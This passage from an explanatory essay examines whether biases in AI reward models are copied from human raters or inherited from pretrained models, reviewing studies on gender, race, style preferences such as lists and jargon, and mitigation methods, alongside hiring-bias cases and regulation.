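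Tuning also made the person's apparent gender more consistent within each video. It stayed the same in every sampled frame in 89% of the original generator's videos and in 98% after tuning with HPSv2.0. The other two reward models had a similar but smaller effect, so this was not a result of favoring men. A generator can therefore lose its random errors and keep its bias, as a model of admissions tutors can.

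### Why the ethnicity results don't show copying

Cai and colleagues also report that the raters strongly preferred White people, because White people's share was 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, higher than any other group's. These shares can't establish a preference unless we know how many White people were in the images the raters chose from. The mostly male résumés at Amazon are hard to interpret for the same reason.

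The reward models did not match the supposed preference. Compared with CLIP, HPSv2.0 moved slightly away from White people and toward Middle Eastern people. HPSv2.1 also moved away from White people. PickScore moved slightly in the same direction, but that could be chance.

Tuning with HPSv2.0 seems to have barely changed how often White people appear in the videos, from 89% before tuning to 87% after it. These shares are inferred from the paper's index of over-representation, which falls from 0.64 to 0.37 and so makes the change look much larger. The paper defines the index as a group's share minus one seventh, for the seven ethnic groups, but that would give some groups negative shares. The numbers work if the index instead subtracts an equal share among only the groups that appeared, which were four before tuning and two afterwards. The shares then add up to 100% for every model.

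On the same reading, White people appear in 93% of the videos after tuning with HPSv2.1 and 88% after tuning with PickScore. None of the reward models changed White people's share much. But after tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, the few Black and East Asian people disappeared, leaving only White and Middle Eastern people.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Reward models for text can have biases that involve no demographic group. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features of style: list formatting, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that the model had rewritten both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

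Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15%, and both the models and people preferred the version with a list about nine times in ten. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

To find where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the original raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists therefore appears in the training labels, in the reward models and among new judges, which is good evidence that the models copied it. It may not be a bias, since a list can be easier to read.

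When only one of two answers used jargon, the original raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate would score the answer with jargon 0.18 points higher. In a test where the answers differ only in jargon, even that small advantage would make the model pick the answer with jargon every time, though the raters preferred it only slightly.

That doesn't explain why the new judges favored the added jargon much less than the models did. One likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise. Raters may have chosen answers for the expertise, while the reward models learned to reward the terms. The researchers then added the terms without the expertise. If this is right, the models learned a real pattern in the raters' choices but not what the raters valued. The essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary makes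 the same mistake.

The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to trace. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the raters' choices in the training sample as with people's choices in the new test, so the original raters don't seem to have liked vague answers more than the new judges did, but the reward models clearly did. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test the language models the reward models started from, so they can't say whether those models already had the preference.

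But unlike the AI judges in the same study, the reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but the collection combines several datasets. If AI models supplied some of the labels, the preferences in the data belong partly to those models.

### What the starting model contributes

GRADE began with no weight on any feature of an application, and a feature gained weight only if it helped to predict the committee's decisions. A reward model starts with everything its underlying language model has learned. Training on raters' choices changes the reward model but may leave earlier preferences in place, especially on subjects the raters' comparisons rarely covered.

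In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every possible one-word answer. Psychologists had already classified many of the words as agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, or communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

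Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect real preferences. The difference is relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

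This comparison alone can't identify the source, because developers had trained the ten models on different preference data. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models before reward training. Llama was already more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words, and Gemma was more likely to answer with communion words. This held for both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the earlier ones that had only learned to continue text. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma.

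They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings, so any remaining difference had to come from the starting models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The raters' choices moved the models toward each other, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raising its scores for words such as "families".

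Training on more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which largely closed at about 100,000 comparisons. Many developers have used fewer than that. Bai and colleagues described ordinary training as relying on tens of thousands of human labels. Even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Llama and a third starting model, Qwen, which favored communion words more strongly than Gemma did. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but the models' developers had used a method that deliberately preserves much of the starting model.

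If two reward models learn from identical choices and still disagree, at least one of them is not an accurate model of the raters. Christian and colleagues' experiment therefore rules out the simplest version of the claim that a reward model mirrors the people who trained it. It does not show that starting models matter this much on every subject. Few raters compare one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world, so the labels probably contained little information about how to rank such answers. The raters' choices may matter more than the starting model on common subjects, such as how long or how polite an answer should be.

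The starting model learned preferences from text written by people other than the raters the developer hired to judge responses, so changing the raters would not remove those preferences.

### The same answer for a different user

A reward model may also give the same answer a different score depending on who asked. Demir and colleagues tested this with 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. The prompts asked for things like cooking instructions, where the difference should not matter. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept those that contained no words for race or gender and scored each one twice, once with each version of the prompt.

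The reward model, a recent one from the Skywork series, usually gave the identical response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person:

| | White rather than black | Male rather than female |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average gain in points | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gain for responses written to the white or male prompt | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Gain for responses written to the black or female prompt | 0.15 | 0.09 |

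If the reward model simply added a fixed amount for white and male people, the last two rows would be equal. Demir and colleagues split the gain into a flat preference of about 0.24 points for white and male prompts and a bonus when a response is scored with the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The flat preference cancels during training, which only compares responses to the same prompt with each other. The bonus does not cancel, so training can reward a policy for answering the two groups differently.

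Raters also compare only responses to the same prompt, so they could not have taught the model the flat preference directly. It may have come from the starting model, a version of Qwen, or it may be a side effect of the raters' choices. A reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text, so if raters disliked certain words in responses, the model might also give lower scores to prompts that contain them.

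The smaller bonus could have come from raters who preferred answers that suited the person described. It could also have come from AI models, because the developers of this Skywork series used both people and AI to select the preference data. Demir and colleagues tested only one reward model and did not trace its bias to a source.

They also cite a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that putting a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of otherwise identical responses changed reward models' preferences. Because the statement was part of the response, an effect like this would not cancel.

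### Whose opinions earn high scores?

Elle compared seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups, using 493 American survey questions about subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the percentage of respondents in each group who chose each answer.

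The reward models were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from those of certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly similar from one model to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent at all for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

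This pattern is unlikely to have come from the raters, because the seven models came from five developers, who would all have needed raters with similar opinions. The method of comparison may explain part of it. If a reward model gives four answers nearly equal scores, converting the scores to percentages gives each answer about 25%. The model will then look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nobody's opinions. A group that splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 will seem better represented than one that splits 70, 20, 5 and 5.

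Elle also tested for stereotypes and found much less agreement among the models. On one set of questions, a model called Beaver tended to choose stereotyped answers and never chose "unknown", even when the question gave too little information to answer. Two models from the OpenAssistant project often chose "unknown". On a second set, a model called UltraRM preferred stereotyped sentences for every group tested, while several others had no clear preference. All of the models did relatively poorly on questions about disabled people.

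These differences suggest that the stereotypes depend on how developers built each model. But Elle did not examine the raters' choices or the starting models, so either could be responsible. Most of Elle's results are from 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

Dialect biases are also hard to trace to a source. Elle cites 2025 work on African American English by Mire and colleagues as evidence that reward models have these biases. Raters might mark down a response because they consider its dialect incorrect. But even if every rater was fair, the starting model could cause the lower score if its training text contained much less of that dialect. A test that only compares scores for the same message in two dialects can't distinguish between these explanations.

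### Could the raters' working conditions matter?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers how raters are feeling, whereas most research on raters considers who they are. It suggests that stressful or distressing work may change which responses raters prefer, for example by making them more inclined to reward immediate emotional support.

If such changes were random, a large enough dataset would average most of them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that they may not be random, because raters often work for the same companies under the same conditions. Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If one judgment in ten comes from a strained rater, the comforting answer wins 51.5% of comparisons. If eight in ten do, it wins 62%, and collecting more labels under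 the same conditions won't lower that figure.

The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data. Its premise is plausible but unproven for this kind of work. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot responses. Existing preference datasets would also be hard to use for a test because, although they often record when a judgment took place, they don't reliably identify the rater and usually omit workload, breaks and what the rater had seen earlier.

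### Which biases belong to the raters?

The evidence for copying is good in two cases, HPSv2.0's preference for images of men and the text models' preference for lists. In most of the others, a fairly simple comparison is missing:

| Finding | Likely source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 favors images of men | raters' choices | a check that captions and image quality don't explain the choices |
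| Text models favor lists | raters' choices | a check on who or what supplied the labels |
| Text models favor jargon | raters' choices, wrongly generalized | a test that varies jargon and expertise separately |
| Text models favor vague answers | unclear | scores from the starting models |
| PickScore and HPSv2.1 reduce the share of men in videos | unclear | a generator tuned with CLIP alone |
| Llama and Gemma versions favor different values | starting models | tests on subjects that raters often judge |
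| Higher scores for white and male prompts | unclear, but not a direct copy of raters' choices | the same test on the starting model and on other reward models |
| Group opinions and stereotypes | unclear | the raters' choices and the starting models' answers |

Even in the two good cases, we know that the bias came from raters' choices but not which raters made them. The assessors at St George's were a small group of colleagues, but the raters in the image study are anonymous members of a large crowd. The same score gap could arise if most of them slightly preferred images of men or if a few strongly did, and we can't tell which happened. A developer could remove the bias by replacing a minority of the raters only if it came from a few with strong preferences.

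Some datasets record who the raters were. PRISM, one of the datasets Elle used, contains feedback on conversations with language models and each participant's age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics. Researchers could use such data to train separate reward models on different groups' choices, starting from the same language model each time, and see which biases change. Elle used PRISM only to measure how closely existing reward models matched each group.

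## How can copied bias be found and reduced?

Most tests can show that a model is biased without showing whether the bias came from its judges, and each one misses something.

### Changing one thing and scoring again

A counterfactual test only requires scoring the same case twice with some details changed. Collier did this at St George's by changing an applicant's sex and race on the screen. The test works just as well on a neural network that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't require records of who applied or how they later did.

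Testing can also reveal faults unrelated to a protected group. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a test of Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants from video. The same video got a much higher score after the testers digitally added glasses to the applicant or a bookshelf in the background.

Changing only one thing is difficult. A name suggests a person's race, but it may also suggest their age or social class, so a gap between two names doesn't show which of these the model responded to. Using many names for each group helps only if the names don't all share the same associations. Results from one program also may not hold for another. *Workday and Amazon's alleged AI employment biases are among myriad 'oddball results'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a University of Washington study in which AI résumé screening favored names associated with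 white people in 85.1% of cases. Most newer chatbots show either no clear preference or the opposite one.

Dialect is even harder to test, because rewriting a message in African American English changes many words at once, and perhaps also how formal or clear the message seems. If a language model does the rewriting, it may add mistakes or stereotypes that real speakers would not.

Demir and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed rules to swap words. The rules exchange "she" and "he", or "black" and "white", but leave phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. The swaps still require some care, because "her" has to become "him" or "his", depending on the sentence. The rules can't change names or subtler cues, and they swap every matching word, including those that refer to somebody else.

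Fixed rules can't add jargon or vagueness to an answer, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers they tested. Rewriting both versions of each answer helps cancel out the rewriter's style, but it can't remove other changes that come with adding the feature. In one of their examples, the longer answer about exercise mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, none of which appears in the short one. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher may be rewarding the added information rather than the length.

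A counterfactual test also covers only what the tester thinks to change. The college's program penalized dance but didn't receive applicants' sex as an input, so changing an applicant's sex would leave the score the same and the program would appear fair.

The type of question used in a test can also hide a bias. Demir and colleagues trained a small language model with a standard reward model. The trained model seemed less biased than before on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, but its written answers got worse on all four of the researchers' measures: whether the advice would stay the same for another group, whether the answer assumed the same ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided irrelevant remarks about race or gender. Three AI judges scored these answers. On a sample from the starting model, they gave identical ratings 81% of the time,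 but most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, and the judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair.

### Comparing groups

Comparing results by group would detect the penalty for dance, because that program selected 28% of the men and 22% of the women for interviews. The comparison measures the combined effect of all proxies, including those nobody has thought of.

Comparing interview rates can mislead because groups may differ in the quality being judged, so the rates can differ without bias or match despite it. Suppose the women who apply to the college are better than the men by half a point on average, and the tutors take half a point off every woman's score. The two effects cancel out, and the tutors interview 25% of each sex. On merit alone, about 33% of the women and 17% of the men would get an interview, but the equal rates hide this bias.

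The comparison also requires knowing who belongs to which group. For this reason, the commission that investigated St George's wanted application forms to include a question about racial origin. The same problem has come up in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they had obtained contained no ages.

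To look for copied bias in a reward model, developers can compare the quality of the answers that different users get from the policy. They can also check how well the reward model's scores match the choices of different groups of raters. In the earlier example, a reward model matched 74% of all choices but only 10% of the minority's. Finding this gap requires a dataset that records who made each choice.

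### Checking against an outside standard

Neither of these tests shows whether the scores are right. A lottery would treat every group equally and still be a poor way to choose employees. Narayanan argues that much of the hiring industry has this problem. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its software predicts job performance.

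A college can check its selection program against students' later results. If women pass more often than men who had the same score, the program probably undervalues women. But the college has results only for the students it admitted, so it can learn little this way about the applicants it rejected. To learn about them, it would have to admit some applicants at random, which is expensive and hard to justify to the people who lose places.

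Researchers can directly check an answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code that a reward model has scored. For most other responses, the usual alternative is to ask new people to judge them. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for four of their five features. They recruited people online, let each person judge no more than three pairs, and asked for a written reason. The limit kept any one person's taste from dominating the results.

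Fresh judgments can show where a reward model has departed from people's preferences, but not where the people are wrong. Under Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure, an ideal model chooses flattering answers about as often as people do. If the original raters and the new judges both like flattery too much, a model that copied them would get a perfect result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that quality checks based on agreement also miss biases that raters share. A more independent standard might use specialists to check each factual claim, though somebody has to choose the specialists and decide what they look for.

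### Reading the weights

At St George's, anyone who could read the program could find the 15-point penalty for a non-European name. Reading the program is the most direct test, and it can find a biased rule before the program harms anyone. But it works well only when the rules are few and easy to understand.

Even GRADE's 58 weights were easy to misread, including its zero weight on gender. A penalty can also look worse than it is if the human selectors penalized the same thing more heavily.

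A reward model's learned features have no names, so developers can't simply look for a weight on flattery or on a user's race. They have to test the model from the outside and infer what it rewards from the scores it gives, with the same risk of failing to test for the right thing.

### Better labels

If the bias came from the raters, the obvious remedy is to collect new labels. A college could ask different tutors to reread old applications with the names removed, and the developer of a reward model could hire different raters or give raters clearer instructions.

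Adding new labels to the old ones reduces a copied bias less than one might expect. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons in which only one answer contains a list, and the raters chose the list 65% of the time. The developer adds 2,000 comparisons by raters who have learned to ignore formatting, and they choose the list half the time. The list is still chosen in 62.5% of the combined comparisons, and its score advantage falls only from 0.62 to 0.51 points. Discarding the old labels would remove the preference from the data, but the model would also lose everything useful it had learned from them.

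The new raters may have their own biases, especially if they work under the same conditions as the old ones. Clearer instructions can also create new errors, as OpenAI found when its raters seemed to reward too much hedging.

Outcome labels avoid some of these problems in subjects such as mathematics, but many requests have no outcome to record. A request for a eulogy has no correct answer, and a person who asks whether to leave a job will never find out how the other choice would have gone. Developers could record whether users come back, but this measures how much users liked the answers, and flattering answers might score very well. Even better outcome measures, where they exist, may be biased, as exam grades and performance reviews can be.

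### Training on altered answers

Instead of replacing the labels, a developer can add artificial comparisons that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on reward models for each of their five features. For jargon, the method worked as follows:

1. They found comparisons in the training data in which neither answer used jargon.
2. A language model rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon.
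3. They added a new comparison in which the original chosen answer beat the rewritten one.
4. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from another dataset, to keep the training data from becoming too unusual, and trained the reward model further.

This training cut the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average gap between how often the models chose the answer with the added feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the test a coarse measure of how useful the models are in practice.

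The average conceals large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often, so there was no excess preference for either to remove.

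The design of the artificial comparisons makes this likely. The answer with the added feature always loses, so the model learns to penalize the feature rather than give it no weight. In the original data, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one answer used it. If there were 1,000 of these, adding 88 in which the answer with jargon lost would lower that share to 50%. Adding 200 would lower it to about 45%, turning a slight preference into a slight aversion. This count exaggerates the effect, because the rewritten answers had already lost before jargon was added, and the model can learn to score them low partly for their other faults. It still shows why a developer needs to measure a bias before correcting it. A balanced set would also include comparisons in which the better answer has the feature and wins.

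An admissions office could use the same approach by adding copies of old applications to the training data, with the applicant's sex changed and the decision unchanged. Sex would then be less useful for predicting decisions. But if the tutors had unfairly rejected a woman, the copy would add a man with the same file and the same unfair rejection. The program would treat men and women equally, partly by unfairly rejecting some men.

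### Training on matched prompts

Demir and colleagues changed how the policy learned from the reward model, without changing the reward model itself. They used the same kind of matched prompts as in their test of the reward model, and tried to make the policy answer both versions equally well.

Demir and colleagues started with a small language model trained on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people. It treated the groups very similarly but was not very helpful. Ordinary training with the reward model made it more helpful and more biased. They compared ordinary training with four kinds of training that were also designed to keep the answers to each pair alike.

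**Matching the words.** This method penalizes the policy for giving the next word a different probability under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on written answers, because a few inserted words can change the rest of an answer. When users asked how to save money over the long term, the answer for a white user gave general advice about budgeting and investing. The answer for a Black user also repeatedly mentioned Black-led organizations and how Black people save.

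**Averaging the scores** means that the reward model scores each answer under both prompts, with words such as "he" and "she" swapped where necessary, and the policy learns from the average. This lowers the reward for an answer that scores well for only one group. But an answer that scores 10 for one group and 2 for the other, averaging 6, still beats one that scores 5 for both. In practice, the method reduced stereotypes but led the policy to add whole paragraphs about race or gender that nobody had asked for.

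**Matching the average scores.** The policy has to earn the same average score on both prompts. Flat penalties, which cancel out in ordinary training, then affect the policy. If the reward model takes 2 points off every answer whenever the prompt mentions a woman, identical answers will average 8 for men and 6 for women, and training will push the policy to close a score gap that doesn't reflect any difference in the answers.

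**Matching scores under the same prompt.** To fix this, Demir and colleagues reworded the answers written for men to refer to a woman, then scored them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for women. Any points the reward model deducts because of that prompt affect both sets equally. If the reworded answers average 6.5 and the women's own answers average 6, the half-point gap reflects a difference in the answers, and training tries to close it. Training then does the same under the man's prompt.

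The last method got the highest ratings from the AI judges. On prompts that did not involve people, all four methods scored about the same as ordinary training, so the correction did little harm to general quality. When Demir and colleagues doubled the correction's strength, the bias in yes-or-no decisions fell further, but general quality and the judges' ratings fell too.

None of the methods made the policy as even-handed as it had been before reward training. With the best one, answers written for a group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than reworded answers written for the other group. When training used a mix of prompts, the policy trained with the best method answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently, and its bias in yes-or-no decisions was as large as under ordinary training.

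The method can also close a gap by making the better answers worse, because its correction lowers the higher average as well as raising the lower one. Only the ordinary reward for good answers works against this. The results come from one small model, one reward model and two comparisons between groups, so larger systems may respond differently.

### Keeping the raters apart

All the training methods above produce one score for everyone. Another approach is to model each rater separately and decide afterward how to combine the predictions. Gordon and colleagues introduced a version called jury learning, in which a model learns to predict how each rater would label a case. The developer then chooses how many of each kind of person should be on the jury, and the model combines their predicted labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe jury learning as a way to preserve dissenting views that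 a majority label would erase.

In the earlier example with two groups of raters, a jury with eight members from the majority and two from the minority would give response A an average of 74% of the votes, the same as in the pooled data. With five from each group, it would get 50%. The developer can see the effect of changing the jury's makeup without collecting new labels.

Later work supports keeping raters' judgments separate, as some newer reward models do. A study by Davani and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that models that preserve individual raters' perspectives can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks.

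A medical school that recorded who read each form could also fit a model to each assessor and see whose scores dropped for applicants with non-European names. But each assessor may read few forms from these applicants. If five assessors had shared 2,000 forms at St George's equally, and 23% of the applicants had non-European names, each assessor would have read only about 90 forms from them. That might be enough to detect a 15-point penalty but not one of 2 or 3 points.

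Jury learning can't correct a bias that every group of raters shares, and its model of a prejudiced juror reproduces that juror's prejudice. The method also requires knowing who made each choice, which many preference datasets don't record.

### Who gets to correct the raters?

Each of these methods requires someone to decide whose judgment should override the raters'. Whoever hires new raters or picks the jury makes that decision.

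Demir and colleagues worked with experts to develop a policy for deciding whether two prompts should get the same answer, and an AI model used it to label 2,582 pairs. It labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different answers, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach was acceptable for the remaining 466, which included requests for advice before a blind date. The researchers admit that the labels rest on contestable moral claims. They plan to withhold their scoring guidelines so as not to present their view as the truth, but this also makes their choices harder for others to dispute.

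This objection is a reason for developers to decide openly whose judgment counts and to let people outside the company challenge that decision. Developers don't avoid the decision by leaving the raters' choices alone, because that means deciding that the raters' judgment counts.

Narayanan goes further and argues that fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, so asking whether its algorithm is fair is a category error. One of his examples is a risk score that Kentucky judges used when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they used the score, while judges in more mixed urban areas changed less. The disparity did not come from the score being more biased than the judges, so testing the score alone would not have found it.

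Narayanan also argues that statistics can't determine how much inequality an institution ought to correct. In the areas studied in 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighborhoods for cost and efficiency. Narayanan believes that democratic politics should decide how far the company makes up for past injustice, and that experts who answer this question with a fairness formula will meet resistance.

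The argument is persuasive about what audits leave out, but weaker where a program largely decides the outcome by itself. At St George's, removing the penalty for certain names would have given many applicants a better chance, even if nothing else at the school had changed. Narayanan accepts that a discriminatory algorithm is the main problem in some cases, including Amazon's résumé model.

His essay is about systems that make decisions about people, but part of it also applies to chatbots. The effect of a reward model's bias depends on how strongly the developer optimizes the policy for the score, so testing the reward model alone can't show what users will experience. He also wants people to be able to appeal decisions, but a chatbot user has no practical way to contest a reward model's scores.

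Narayanan also cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in advance but discover them by choosing between specific policies. This supports asking raters to compare actual responses, which may reveal preferences that no written principle would capture. But unlike officials, anonymous raters aren't accountable to anyone for their choices.

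### Who has a duty to look?

The commission that investigated St George's held everyone involved in selection responsible for knowing what a program contained. Current hiring laws place more specific duties on employers and software companies.

The European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover many hiring tools, will require providers to examine their training data for bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the rules' start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

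New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a December 2025 state audit criticized the city's enforcement.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023, will test whether a software company is liable for the effects of its tools. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trained its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. The judge rejected claims of deliberate discrimination but let claims about unequal effects proceed. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them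 from suing as a group, and a hearing is due on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

None of these hiring rules clearly requires a chatbot developer to test a reward model. If an employer screens applicants with a chatbot, the rules may cover the finished hiring tool, but an audit of that tool would not have to examine the reward model or the raters whose judgments trained it.
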